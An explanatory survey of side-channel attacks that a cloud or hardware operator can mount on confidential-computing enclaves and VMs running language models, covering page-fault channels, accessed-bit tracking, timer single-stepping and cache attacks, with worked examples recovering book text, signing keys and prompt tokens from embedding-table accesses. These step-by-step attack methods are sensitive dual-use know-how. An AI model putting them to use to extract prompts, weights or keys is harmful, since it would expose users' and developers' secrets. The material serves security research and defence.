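# Side-channel leakage to the infrastructure operator in confidential computing for AI

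## What does confidential computing hide from the operator, and what does it leave visible?

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that protect a running program from the operator, who owns and administers the machine it runs on. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor has to work on unencrypted data, which the operator of a conventional server can copy out of memory. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that the operator never holds, and it prevents the operator's software from altering that memory unnoticed. The operator still decides when the program runs, which memory it gets and what its network link carries, and can observe a good deal as a result. Some of these observations can reveal the program's data indirectly, through a *side channel* such as the time a computation takes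 or the order in which it accesses memory.

Here, the *operator* is whoever controls the physical machine and its privileged software, whether a cloud provider, a rogue employee or an intruder with the same powers. The *host* is the software the operator runs outside the protected program. It is either an ordinary operating system or a *hypervisor*, which creates virtual machines and shares the hardware among them. The protected area is called a *trusted execution environment* (TEE).

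### Whose secrets are at stake

Many organisations that run large language models rent the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the firm Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), explains that in such rentals the hypervisor can usually read and write everything in the customer's virtual machine, and the provider offers background checks and access audits as reassurance. These are promises about staff and do not change what the hardware allows. Intel's white paper on TDX assumes that the party controlling a platform is separate from the party whose data is on it.

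A language model often involves two parties of that second sort, the user, who wants to protect the prompt, and the developer, who wants to protect the *weights*. These are the learned numbers that define the model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training. What needs protection from the operator depends on who owns the machine. A company that serves its own model from its own servers is the operator, so only its users' prompts need protection. When a developer installs a model in a customer's data centre, the customer is the operator, and the weights need protection. On rented cloud hardware, both the prompts and the weights need protection, and the user also has to trust the developer's program, which handles the prompt in plain text.

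Prompts and weights also differ in ways that affect every attack. A prompt may be a few hundred bytes of ordinary language, and the operator may get only one chance to observe it, but language is predictable enough to help the operator infer what the observation missed. Weights run to gigabytes of numbers without that predictability, but they stay the same between requests, so an operator can observe them for months.

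### How the hardware keeps the operator out

The two main server technologies, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, encrypt data as it leaves the processor chip for the memory chips. In SEV-SNP, each virtual machine has its own AES encryption key, which a hardware random number generator produces and software cannot read (AMD, 2020). A hypervisor that reads the machine's private memory gets encrypted bytes. Data inside the chip, including its caches, is unencrypted, as Intel (2026) notes of its own processors, so the processor also needs access rules. It must also hide the contents of the registers, which hold the values a program is currently using. AMD's hardware encrypts them whenever control passes from the virtual machine to the hypervisor. On Intel's processors, Intel-signed software called the TDX module saves the registers in protected memory and wipes them before the hypervisor resumes.

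Encryption alone does not stop tampering. An operator who cannot decrypt memory can still copy the ciphertext and put it back later, so that the program reads a stale value as if it were current. AMD addresses this with a table that records the owner of each 4,096-byte block of memory, and the processor lets only the owner write to that block. This is meant to ensure that a virtual machine reading its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error.

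The processor does not check the hypervisor's reads against AMD's table, because the design relies on encryption to protect the contents. The hypervisor can therefore fetch the ciphertext and see when it changes. Intel's processors attach an ownership mark to each line of memory and return a fixed pattern for such reads. AMD has since added an option called ciphertext hiding, which Asad and colleagues describe as available on current processors.

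*Attestation* gives a remote user or developer evidence that these protections are switched on. It is a signed hardware statement of which software runs in a TEE. At launch on AMD's processors, the hypervisor hands the initial contents of the virtual machine to the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip. The Secure Processor computes a digest of those contents and their layout in memory. The contents are not yet encrypted, so they should contain no secrets. Once running, the virtual machine publishes a public key and requests a report that binds a hash of that key to the digest. The Secure Processor signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret fused into the chip and from the firmware version numbers, so that old firmware with a known vulnerability cannot pass as new. The remote party checks the signature, compares the digest with the expected one,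 and only then sends anything confidential, which for a language model would include the key that decrypts the weights.

Intel's version has an extra stage. The processor first makes a report that only software on the same machine can verify. A protected program then checks the report and signs a statement for outsiders.

Attestation verifies "identity, not behavior," as Asad and colleagues put it. The remote party can use the digest to check which program the machine loaded, but not whether that program behaves as it should. A program that leaks its secrets through its memory access pattern therefore passes attestation, just as a program that doesn't leak them would.

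### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's earlier technology, SGX, dates from 2015 and protects an *enclave*, a part of one process, so the developer has to split the program. In its SGX developer guide, Intel advises identifying the secrets and the code that works on them, moving both into a separate library, and keeping that library small, because less code usually means fewer defects. The enclave cannot call the operating system directly. It has to go through the untrusted rest of the program, which can observe the request, answer falsely or not answer. The untrusted part also chooses the order in which it calls the enclave's functions. The host's operating system manages the enclave's memory as it does for any other process.

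A *confidential virtual machine* (confidential VM), as implemented by Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, puts the boundary around a complete virtual machine, including its operating system. Applications need no changes, so a model server can run inside with the many libraries it depends on, but the code that everyone must trust then includes a whole operating system. The effect on side channels is less obvious and depends on who maintains which page table.

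### Pages, faults and caches

A program uses virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using a *page table* that the operating system maintains. The table maps memory in blocks called *pages*, usually 4,096 bytes each. For example, virtual address 20,500 is 20 bytes into page 5, because 5 × 4,096 = 20,480. If the table maps page 5 to physical page 812, the processor accesses physical address 812 × 4,096 + 20 = 3,325,972. Each page's entry in the table also has permission bits that allow or forbid reading, writing and execution.

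When the entry is missing or forbids the access, the processor interrupts the program and hands control to the operating system. This is a *page fault*, and it is routine in normal operation. For example, an operating system short of memory may move an idle page to disk and mark it absent. When the program next accesses that page, a fault occurs, and the operating system loads the page back so the program can continue. The fault therefore has to identify the page to the operating system. The operator controls the operating system that handles an enclave's page faults, and in 2015 researchers developed an attack that uses deliberate page faults, called the *controlled channel*.

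A virtual machine adds another translation. The operating system inside it (the guest) keeps a page table as before, but the "physical" page 812 in that table is only a number in the guest's own address space. A nested page table then maps guest page 812 to a real page, perhaps number 90,211. The guest's own table is in private memory, hidden from the operator, but the host needs some control over the nested table because it has to divide the real memory among all its virtual machines. On AMD's processors, the hypervisor edits the nested table itself. On Intel's, the TDX module keeps the nested table for private pages, and the hypervisor must call the module to add, remove or block entries. On both, when the nested translation fails, the hypervisor receives the number of the guest page because it has to supply the memory.

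Control of the nested table would also let the hypervisor swap a different real page in under the guest without the guest noticing. AMD blocks this by having the guest confirm each of its pages once. A substitute page is unconfirmed, so the guest's next access to it raises an exception, and the guest can treat this as a sign of a misbehaving hypervisor and shut down. This protects what the guest reads, but the hypervisor can still learn that the guest read something.

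*Caches* give the operator a finer view than pages do. Memory chips are slow compared with the processor, so the processor keeps recently used data in caches, which store it in *cache lines* of 64 bytes, 64 to a page. Intel's analysis of speculative-execution side channels explains that a quick access means the data was in a nearby cache, while a slow one means it may not have been. The host and the confidential VM share some of these caches, so the activity of one changes the other's access times. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the observer measures the delay and doesn't need to read the data.

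### What the host still controls

The host keeps its powers because something has to allocate the machine's resources. According to Asad and colleagues, a fully privileged hypervisor under SEV-SNP can choose the physical pages that back a guest's memory, edit the nested page table, intercept and inject interrupts, pause and resume the guest, and run the devices the guest relies on. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control, for instance through a timer, and can terminate a guest without its cooperation. Intel likewise leaves the hypervisor in charge of resources under TDX and does not aim to protect against denial of service.

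An operator who controls scheduling can stop a program at a chosen moment and check the caches and page tables right then, which ties each observation to a short stretch of the computation. At every stop, the hypervisor also receives a code for the reason, even though the registers are encrypted. Intel's TDX limits some of these powers. It does not let the hypervisor inject exceptions into the guest, and Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues note in *TDXRay* that it also has a countermeasure against *single-stepping*, which means interrupting a protected program after every or almost every instruction.

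Disks and network cards lie outside the boundary. Data travels to and from them through shared memory that the guest's private key does not cover, so AMD tells customers to encrypt their disks and use protocols such as HTTPS. Encryption hides the contents, but the operator still sees the size and timing of every message and the position of every block the guest reads from the disk.

### One request through a language model

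A small model with a billion two-byte weights occupies 2 gigabytes, or nearly half a million memory pages. The weights arrive at the machine encrypted. The program inside the TEE decrypts them with the key it received after attestation and keeps them in private memory for as long as the server runs.

A request comes in through the host's network card, and the program decrypts it in private memory. The tokeniser then splits the text into *tokens*, which are numbered words or word fragments, by looking up fragments in a vocabulary table. Hornetz and colleagues single out this step because its memory accesses depend on the text and it typically runs on the main processor, even where a graphics processor (GPU) does the heavy arithmetic.

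Each token number selects one row of the embedding table, which is part of the weights. The row is a list of numbers that represents the token in the rest of the computation. A row of 2,048 two-byte entries takes up 4,096 bytes, exactly one page. An operator who knows where the table begins and which of its pages the program has just read can therefore narrow the token down to one row or two neighbouring ones without decrypting anything. Other row widths change how precisely a page identifies the token, but the address still depends on the token.

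After that, the computation is mostly multiplication. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer combines them with its own weight matrices and with stored results from earlier tokens. The intermediate values are called *activations*. They are small compared with the weights. In this example, the list passed from one layer to the next takes one page per token, although the stored results grow with the conversation. An ordinary dense model reads every matrix in the same order for every token, whatever the user wrote, so the operator learns little from the order. Some models instead contain a router that uses the activations to choose which blocks of weights each token passes through, so the access pattern again depends on the text.

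The final layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, converts it to text and sends the text encrypted. It also feeds the token back into the model to compute the next one, so it looks up the reply's tokens in the embedding table, just as it did the prompt's.

Two gigabytes of weights will not fit in the caches of most processors, so the processor repeatedly reads them from the memory chips through the decryption engine. The activations for the current token can stay on the chip, unencrypted, in registers and caches. With a confidential GPU, the layer weights and most of the activations move to the GPU's own memory, while the tokeniser usually stays on the CPU.

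### What AMD and Intel exclude

A *threat model* specifies which attackers and attacks a system should resist. AMD's treats the hypervisor, the host's firmware and all other virtual machines as malicious and possibly working together. But AMD excludes most side channels, and gives different reasons for different ones.

AMD's white paper attributes cache attacks to flaws in the software under attack. It gives the example of Prime+Probe, in which an attacker fills the cache with its own data and later times its accesses to find out which data the victim has displaced. This works only against programs whose memory accesses depend on a secret. Modern cryptographic libraries already avoid such code, since the same attack threatens ordinary computers, and AMD makes customers responsible for choosing software that takes the same care. AMD classes the monitoring of page faults and performance counters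 separately, as fingerprinting. It argues that this typically reveals which application is running, whereas the sensitive part of a virtual machine is usually its data.

The fingerprinting argument holds only for programs whose page accesses depend on their code and not on their data. The embedding lookup is a counterexample, because the page number reveals the prompt even if the code is public and everyone knows which model is running. AMD's word "typically" leaves room for such cases, but the exclusion still applies to them. The company's position has not changed since. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026), a bulletin about a research toolkit for tracing side channels on SEV-SNP, classes every technique in the research as known, documented and out of scope. It recommends using constant-time algorithms and avoiding secret-dependent data accesses, and it points to two features of AMD's Zen 5 processors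 that deal with visible ciphertext and with performance counters.

In its TDX white paper, Intel accepts that a hostile host can program page tables to cause faults, but the attacks it lists are injection, replay and remapping, not side channels. Intel has been more direct about SGX. Van Bulck and colleagues quote its statement that "it is the enclave developer's responsibility to address side-channel attack concerns". Hornetz and colleagues read the TDX threat model the same way. When they published their attack on prompts, Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that the attack relies on "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources and that software inside the TEE can prevent it. Google also set aside leaks of memory-access patterns in its security review of TDX 1.5.

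Intel's *Security Best Practices for Side Channel Resistance* (2019) recommends keeping the flow of execution and the sequence of memory accesses the same whatever the secret is. Code whose memory accesses have this property is called *data-oblivious*. The guidance draws its examples mainly from cryptography and password checks, and it advises most programmers to use libraries written by experts, partly because a compiler can undo careful code by inserting a shortcut. This is sound advice for a cipher, which is short and which specialists have studied for decades, but it is much harder to follow for a model server. Hornetz and colleagues object that application developers lack practical, general-purpose tools even to measure such leaks. Incentives are also split, because the developer has to make the repair but the user is the one harmed if a prompt leaks. Intel also acknowledges that a cache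 mechanism it added to keep hostile software away from TEE memory can itself serve as a more precise side channel, down to a single cache line.

Physical attacks are also largely out of scope. AMD's and Intel's memory encryption helps against a thief who removes the memory chips and analyses them elsewhere. AMD excludes attacks on the memory connection of a running machine because it judges that they are very complex and require a lot of local access and resources. University teams have since carried out such attacks with an *interposer*, a circuit board between processor and memory that observes or alters the traffic between them. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) also said that the work did not change its own out-of-scope statement.

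Intel's memory encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. An attacker learns little from capturing the ciphertext once, but can build up a dictionary by recording it repeatedly. Intel's technical paper therefore rates confidentiality against physical attackers as partial, and it promises no protection against physical replay. An optional integrity mode helps with some forms of tampering.

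The exclusion of physical attacks is a problem for a reader who wants protection from the operator, because the company that runs the hypervisor typically also owns the building. Asad and colleagues observe that the SEV-SNP model treats that company's host software as untrusted but treats the company itself as a trusted keeper of the hardware. In its statement on interposers, Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to understand how the platform is physically protected, and adds that platform owners can show which machines are theirs by identifying the certificates they hold.

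## How can an operating system learn secrets from page faults?

A page fault shows the operating system which page a program needs, so an operator can track which pages the program uses by causing faults on purpose. The operating system marks pages as inaccessible although they are still in memory, lets the program run, and records which page causes each fault. *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) introduced this technique and used it to extract a whole book from a protected program.

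The host first withdraws access to a chosen set of pages by editing their entries in the page table. When the program reaches one of these pages, the processor stops it, hides its registers and gives the host the page number. The host records the number and restores access so that the program can continue. It also withdraws access to the page the program has just left, so that a return to that page causes a new fault. Otherwise, each page would appear in the record only once. The program then repeats the interrupted instruction and gets the usual result after a delay.

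The host gets an almost noise-free, ordered list of page numbers, but never sees the contents of the pages. A cache attack relies on small timing differences, which other programs on the machine disturb, so the attacker usually has to average over many runs. Xu and colleagues point out that this had confined such attacks mostly to cryptographic keys, which programs use repeatedly. A page fault either happens or does not, so one run is enough, even for a document that the program processes only once. A decade later, *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025), which uses the channel to attack neural network weights, still describes it as fully deterministic.

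The host's record of page accesses still has small gaps. For example, a single instruction can straddle two pages, and if the host allowed access to only one of them at a time, the program would fault back and forth forever. The host therefore has to allow access to both, and until the next fault it cannot see the order in which the program accesses them.

### Reading four secret bits

Suppose a program holds the secret bits 1011 and works through them in a loop. The loop's code is on page 10. For each 1 the loop calls a function on page 11, and for each 0 it calls a function on page 12. The host knows this layout because it has its own copy of the program, though not of the secret. At the start, the host leaves page 10 accessible and blocks access to pages 11 and 12.

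The first bit is 1, so the program jumps to page 11 and faults. The host writes down 11, opens page 11 and closes page 10. When the function finishes, the program returns to the loop and faults again, so the host writes down 10, opens page 10 and closes page 11. The second bit is 0, and the next fault is on page 12. After four bits the list reads:

11, 10, 12, 10, 11, 10, 11, 10

Every second entry is the return to the loop. The others are 11, 12, 11, 11, which stand for 1, 0, 1, 1.

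The same method works when the secret selects data instead of code. If a program increments one of two counters depending on the secret, and the counters are on different pages, the page fault shows which counter it changed.

### What the page number leaves out

Because a page has 2¹² bytes, the last 12 bits of an address give the position within the page. The operating system does not need them to resolve a fault, so SGX sets them to zero before it reports the address. If an access to address 20,500 causes a fault, the operating system sees 20,480, the start of page 5.

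The attack above would fail if both functions were on page 11. The host would see 11, 10 repeated four times, whatever the bits were, and would learn the secret's length but not its value. But functions usually call other functions. Suppose the function for 1 calls a helper on page 13 and the function for 0 does not. A 1 then produces 11, 13, 11, 10 and a 0 produces 11, 10, so the host can tell the bits apart even though both functions start on the same page.

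Xu and colleagues searched for such patterns systematically. They ran their own unprotected copy of each application so they could record full addresses. For each function or piece of data of interest, they looked for the shortest sequence of pages that led to it and to nothing else in the recordings. Two or three pages were usually enough. The method depends on how complete the recordings are, because a path that the program never took during preparation might produce the same sequence.

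Watching every page would slow the program badly, so the host watches only the pages in the useful sequences. That creates false matches. If page B is not on the watch list, a visit to pages A, B and C looks like a visit to A and C. The team checked for these cases and added the missing pages to the list.

The compiler also affects what leaks. It may copy a short function into the code that calls it, which leaves no jump to observe. Xu and colleagues compiled their targets with the usual optimisations, so their results already allow for this.

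### Text and images from Haven and InkTag

Xu and colleagues attacked two research systems, Haven and InkTag, that were meant to run existing applications safely on an untrusted operating system. Haven puts a Windows application into an SGX enclave with a library that provides the Windows functions it needs. InkTag relies on a trusted hypervisor, which encrypts the application's memory and checks every change that the Linux host makes to the page table. The host can still move pages to disk, so the attack faked these moves. Processors with SGX were not yet available, so the Haven experiments ran a prototype on an ordinary Intel processor.

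Two of the three targets processed text. One was FreeType, a library that draws letters on the screen. Each letter has its own drawing commands, so FreeType takes a different route through its code to draw each one. The team selected a few code pages so that the number of page faults while FreeType drew a character identified that character. They had FreeType draw the text of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, a file of 213,087 bytes and 39,719 words, ten times on each system. The recovered file was identical to the original every time.

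Hunspell, a spelling checker, was harder to attack. It first loads its dictionary into a table, where each word's position depends on its letters, and later looks up each word of the document there. Since the dictionary is public and Hunspell loads it in order, the host can watch the loading and record which data pages belong to each word. When the same series of pages appears during a lookup, the host can identify the word. A tokeniser searches its vocabulary table in a similar way, though the table's layout in memory may differ.

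Some dictionary words shared their pages with others. About 75% of words on Haven and 78% on InkTag had a unique pattern, and no pattern matched more than ten words. Xu and colleagues chose between the candidates using a statistical model of English that scored sequences of up to three words. This raised the share of the book's words recovered exactly from 64% to 89% on Haven, and from 68% to 90% on InkTag. Another 7% were recovered without a prefix or suffix, because Hunspell strips these when it cannot find a word. The remaining 3.9% on Haven and 2.7% on InkTag were missing or wrong. Punctuation was lost, and in one passage "winged" became "wine" and the name Grimm became "grill", but the text was still easy to follow.

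The third target, libjpeg, decodes images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Its main decoding function fits on a single page, so the code pages reveal nothing about the picture. However, the function has a shortcut for rows and columns of a block that have one uniform value, and this shortcut accesses data pages less often. The number of faults per block therefore indicates how much detail the block contains. Plotting each block's count as one dot gives a small picture in which the outlines stand out. A photograph of 1,920 by 1,282 pixels yields a picture of roughly 240 by 160. The team tried 18 images and could make out the important features in most of them. They judged the results by eye, so there is no error rate to compare with those for text.

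The host also needs to know where each library is in memory. Many systems load libraries at random addresses to make attacks harder, but neither Haven nor InkTag did. In a separate test on ordinary Windows, the first two code faults in each library were enough to identify it, and the attack located every library correctly in ten runs of each application.

All this takes time, because every fault interrupts the program. Xu and colleagues reported these figures:

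| Task | Haven: normal time | Haven: under attack | Haven: faults | InkTag: normal time | InkTag: under attack | InkTag: faults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FreeType, whole book | 5.16 s | 19.3 s | 28.9 million | 8.72 s | 280.21 s | 53.0 million |
| Hunspell, whole book | 0.12 s | 2.94 s | 5.8 million | 0.12 s | 11.95 s | 2.4 million |
| libjpeg, 562 KB photograph | 0.08 s | 16.77 s | 35.8 million | 0.12 s | 42.59 s | 9.0 million |

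A user might notice the attack if a photograph took 200 times as long to open. Xu and colleagues argue that realistic tasks would attract less attention, since an application seldom draws a whole book at once. For 5 KB of text, about a screenful, the attack raised the time on Haven from 0.18 to 0.52 seconds, which could pass for an ordinary delay in a cloud service. On InkTag, the same text took 6.62 seconds, which is harder to overlook. The Haven figures exclude the overhead of SGX itself and would probably be higher on a real enclave, because the processor does extra work each time it leaves and re-enters one.

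### Keys from cryptographic libraries

Cryptographic libraries are a harder target than FreeType, Hunspell and libjpeg, which were not written to resist side channels. Developers had been defending cryptographic libraries against cache and timing attacks for years. In *Preventing Your Faults from Telling Your Secrets*, Shinde, Chua and colleagues (2015) examined 24 routines in two widely used libraries, Libgcrypt and OpenSSL, and found that ten leaked through page faults with both compilers they tried.

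In one version of the attack, the operating system gives the program access to at most three pages at a time, one for code and two for data, because an Intel instruction needs no more. Accessing any other page causes a fault. In ordinary Linux programs, about one access in ten crosses to another page, so the operating system observes a fault roughly every ten instructions.

The abstract reports an average leak of 27% of the secret bits and a maximum of 100%. The average covers only the 10 of the 24 routines that leaked, and their individual results range from under 1% to 100%. Blowfish and Triple DES, for example, are excluded because they did not leak in either library. Every memory access that depended on the secret stayed within one page.

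The total loss was in EdDSA, a method of signing messages. To sign, the program picks a secret number *r* for that message and multiplies a public point on a curve by it. Libgcrypt's code went through *r* one bit at a time. It performed a doubling for every bit and an addition only when the bit was 1, much like the loop in the four-bit example. The page list therefore gave all 512 bits of *r*. The signature that the program publishes contains the value

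*S* = *r* + *h* · *d*,

where *d* is the long-term private key and *h* is a hash that anyone can compute. Someone who knows *r* can solve for *d* = (*S* − *r*) / *h* and forge signatures from then on. The RSA code in the same library leaked about 61% of the bits of its secret exponents, although the exact share depends on the key.

The leak in AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, was smaller and came from data tables. Libgcrypt combined each byte of the key with a byte of the message and looked up the result in one of four tables, each with 256 entries. With one compiler, two of the tables happened to cross a page boundary, leaving 28 entries on the first page and 228 on the second. If the message is all zeros and four key bytes are 26, 62, 9 and 70, the program accesses the first page, the second, the first and the second.

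A lookup on the first page leaves 28 of 256 possible values, so it reveals log₂(256/28), or about 3.2 bits. A lookup on the second page reveals less than 0.2 bits. Each round of the cipher makes eight lookups in the two affected tables. Shinde and colleagues put the leak at 25 bits of the key, which corresponds to all eight lookups landing on the first page. A single encryption of a random message would reveal only about 4 bits on average. In the attack they describe, the operator can choose the messages and keeps varying them until every lookup lands on the first page.

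The second compiler split the two tables in half, so each lookup revealed exactly one bit and the leak fell to 8 bits. The programmer controlled neither result and may not have known about the boundary. The experiments exaggerate the danger to AES in one respect, because the team turned off the processor's built-in AES instructions, which do not use such tables. They also ran on PodArch, an emulated system similar to SGX, rather than on SGX hardware.

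Shinde and colleagues proposed a compiler that makes a program access the same pages in the same order whatever the secret is. Other researchers left the program's accesses unchanged and tried to hide the faults from the host.

### Reading page accesses without faults

*T-SGX* (Shih, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses transactional memory, a feature of some Intel processors that groups instructions into a transaction, which either completes or has no effect. If a page fault occurs during a transaction, the processor undoes the unfinished work and jumps to a handler inside the program, without notifying the operating system. T-SGX wraps each small block of enclave code in a transaction, so the operating system can withdraw access to a page but isn't notified when the enclave tries to use it. If the same block fails too many times in a row, the enclave shuts down. The operating system can learn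 from the shutdown which page was accessed, but for at most one page, and the enclave's owner has to agree before it starts again.

Van Bulck, Weichbrodt and colleagues showed in *Telling Your Secrets Without Page Faults* (2017) that the host can track which pages an enclave uses without causing faults. The processor reads the page table to translate an address, even when the access is allowed. It sets an *accessed* bit in an entry when it first uses that entry, and a *dirty* bit when the program first writes to the page. Operating systems use these bits to decide which pages to move to disk. The team confirmed that Intel's processors also set them for enclaves. The host can therefore clear the bits, let the enclave run, and check which ones the processor has set again. *TrEEStealer* (2026), a paper on an attack against decision trees inside enclaves, still lists both page faults and page-table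 data among the host's sources of information.

The host could still track the enclave's memory use if the bits were hidden, because the page table is in ordinary memory and its entries pass through the ordinary caches. The host can remove an entry from the caches and later time how long it takes to read it. A fast read means that the processor has fetched the entry in the meantime to translate one of the enclave's addresses. Fast reads were at least 150 processor cycles shorter than slow ones, which is easy to measure. This method is coarser than reading the bits. A cache line holds eight 8-byte entries, so the host learns only which group of eight neighbouring pages, or 32 KB of memory, the enclave used.

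Neither trace alone gives an ordered list of the pages used. An accessed bit shows that the enclave used a page at least once, not when or how often. The processor also keeps recent translations in a small internal store and does not read the page table again for those pages. SGX empties this store whenever something interrupts the enclave. Van Bulck and colleagues exploited this with a program on a second processor core that monitors one page, the trigger, and interrupts the enclave as soon as the enclave uses it. The host then records which other pages the enclave has used since the last interruption and lets it continue.

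In the four-bit example, suppose the loop also calls a function on page 14 once for every bit, and the host makes that page the trigger. Between two interruptions, the accessed bits show pages 10 and 11 for a 1, and pages 10 and 12 for a 0. The host gets a series of page sets instead of a list of pages, but here the sets contain the same information.

When the watcher relied on the accessed bit, the interruption came slightly late, after the enclave had completed about 430 more instructions of the simplest kind. With a more refined cache measurement, the watcher stopped the enclave within the same instruction in 99.84% of 10,000 trials.

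The team tested the attack on a laptop with SGX, using the EdDSA code from Libgcrypt that Shinde and colleagues had attacked. Using accessed bits, they recovered all 512 bits of the session key, interrupting the enclave about 60,000 times for one version of the library and 40,000 times for a later one. Using cache timing, they recovered 485 of the 512 bits in a single run with about 130,000 interruptions. If the positions of the missing 27 bits are known, a computer can try all of the roughly 134 million possible combinations.

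Libgcrypt's developers had tried to protect this code. For numbers marked as sensitive, the older version always performed the addition, but it still used a branch to decide whether to keep the result, and that branch called a function on another page. The newer version removed the branch but did not mark the session key as sensitive, so signing used the unprotected code. Van Bulck and colleagues supplied a fix, which the developers adopted.

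### Why hiding the faults was not enough

T-SGX prevents the host from receiving a fault, but the processor still consults the host's page table for every new translation. An operator who withdraws no permissions causes no faults, so T-SGX has nothing to suppress. The operator's extra interrupts abort transactions, but T-SGX has to tolerate some aborts because ordinary interrupts also cause them. According to Van Bulck and colleagues, it allows up to ten failures in a row for each block, and their attack stays below that limit. They argue this from the design of T-SGX, as the code they attacked had not been compiled with it. The same reasoning applies to a hardware change that Shinde and colleagues proposed, which would report faults to the enclave first.

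Van Bulck and colleagues accept that a defence which watches for interruptions would probably detect their attack, which causes tens of thousands of them. One such defence, Déjà Vu, keeps a clock running inside the enclave and checks whether the program is taking too long. But an attacker can learn some secrets without interruptions, because knowing that the program used a certain page even once can be enough. Another team had found that a second program sharing the same processor core could push out the stored translations without interrupting the enclave.

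More thorough defenses change what the host can observe. Data-oblivious code leaves no differences for the host to detect at page level, whether through faults, accessed bits or cache timing. Van Bulck and colleagues recommend it for small enclaves with high security needs, but expect it to be too slow for large existing applications. Sanctum, a research processor design, instead moves the page table into the enclave, where the operating system can't read it. On Intel's processors, a hypervisor could still observe page accesses after this change, because its nested page table has its own accessed and dirty bits, which the processor sets when the enclave uses its memory.

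## How can the operator see more than which page was touched?

A page trace doesn't show where in a page an access falls or what the program does between faults. Hähnel, Cui and Peinado (2017), in *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems*, used the cache to locate accesses within a page and timer interrupts to stop the program more often. Later researchers also got information from the encrypted memory itself, since the hypervisor can read the ciphertext on many AMD processors.

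### Stopping the program with a timer

An operating system shares a processor among programs by setting a timer. When the timer runs out, the processor interrupts the current program and returns control to the operating system. A hostile host can set the timer so short that the program completes only one or a few instructions between interrupts.

The timer that Hähnel and colleagues describe is coarse. It ticks at 25 MHz while the processor runs at 4 GHz, so 160 processor cycles pass between ticks. A timer interrupt also carries no address, unlike a page fault, so they checked the accessed and dirty bits in the page table to find out which pages the program had used before each interrupt.

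Hähnel and colleagues tested the method on `strlen`, a standard function that measures the length of a text by reading one character at a time until it reaches a zero byte. A short text usually fits on one page, and so does the loop that reads it, so page faults don't reveal the length. With the timer, the host can count the reads. The word "The" produces four, one for each letter and one for the zero byte. They got the length right in 99.98% of cases, although the timer needed careful tuning.

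*SGX-Step* (Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx, 2017) is a general framework for controlling SGX enclaves with timer interrupts, and other researchers have since used it in many attacks. It sets the timer immediately before the enclave resumes, so that little other code can disturb the timing. It also slows the next instruction, which makes it easier to interrupt. According to *AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025), the host does this by clearing the accessed bit of an enclave page, which forces the processor to run an internal routine to set the bit again before it can complete the instruction. The delay gives a coarse timer enough time to interrupt an instruction that would normally finish almost at once.

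*AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the original tests, over 97% of the interrupts stopped the enclave after exactly one instruction. The rest arrived too early, before the enclave had completed an instruction, and none arrived too late. The host can recognise early interrupts because the accessed bit is still clear. By leaving these out, it gets an exact count of the enclave's instructions. *SEV-Step* (Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar framework for confidential VMs on AMD's processors.

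### What an instruction count adds

Counting instructions can reveal secrets that the page trace hides. In the loop that processes the secret bits 1011, the page trace hides the bits if the functions for 1 and 0 are both on page 11 and call nothing else. Suppose the function for 1 has five instructions and the function for 0 has two. The host uses page faults to detect when the program enters and leaves page 11, and single-steps it in between. It counts 5, 2, 5 and 5 instructions, which reveals the bits 1011.

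Because the count is exact, the method needs only one run, so it works on secrets that a program uses only once, such as the random number in a signature. Constable and colleagues list several such attacks. One, CopyCat, extracted complete keys from several popular cryptographic libraries and defeated a compiler technique designed specifically to withstand SGX-Step. Another recovered a full AES key by counting the passes of a `strlen` loop in Intel's software kit for SGX, even though the enclave used the processor's AES instructions, which avoid the leaky lookup tables.

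A programmer could give both functions the same number of instructions, but the instructions may still take different times. A processor finishes the current instruction before it responds to an interrupt, so the delay indicates how long that instruction took. An attack called Nemesis used these delays to infer the type of instruction, and in some cases the values it worked on or whether its data came from the cache. The host can also keep the enclave from finishing an instruction and repeat a noisy measurement, such as power consumption, as often as it likes.

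The host can tell which function ran without stepping through the program exactly one instruction at a time. Intel's AEX-Notify lets an enclave speed up its next instruction so that a timer interrupt cannot reliably land on it, but Dutly and colleagues found two ways around this. When the secret stays the same between runs, the host can average many imprecise counts, because a five-instruction function receives more interrupts on average than a two-instruction one. When the secret changes every time, the host delays each interrupt until the shorter function would already have finished. If the interrupt still lands inside the function, the program must have run the longer one. They obtained an ECDSA signing key this way from an enclave with AEX-Notify switched on. Their attack requires a processor feature that lets two threads share a core, because it runs a second thread on the enclave's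 core.

### Locating an access within a page

Besides using timers to learn when something happened, the host can use caches to learn where. A cache consists of *sets*, each with room for a few lines, and the memory address determines which set a line goes into. The smallest cache in a processor often has 64 sets, the same as the number of lines in a page, so the set number gives the line's position within its page. For example, address 21,000 is 520 bytes into page 5. Dividing 520 by the line size of 64 bytes gives 8 and a remainder, so the address is in line 8, counting from 0, and uses set 8. A host that knows both the page and the set has narrowed the access from 4,096 bytes to 64.

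The host can run Prime+Probe, the fill-and-time attack in AMD's example, on a single cache set. If the host's own data in that set has become slow to read, the victim has probably used a line in the same set. The host needs no access to the victim's memory. However, line 8 of every page uses set 8, so the measurement on its own does not identify the page.

Flush+Reload, the method behind the timing attack on page-table entries, avoids this ambiguity because it removes one particular line from the cache and then re-reads it. This requires the attacker to be able to read that line, and the host can read its own page table but not an enclave's private memory.

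Giner, Neela and Gruss found a way around the restriction on AMD SEV-SNP with an attack they call Cohere+Reload. The hypervisor can read a guest's memory in encrypted form, so the caches can contain an encrypted and a decrypted copy of the same line. To keep the copies consistent, the processor removes one when software accesses the other. The hypervisor can therefore load the encrypted copy and check later whether it is still there. If it is gone, the guest has probably used that line.

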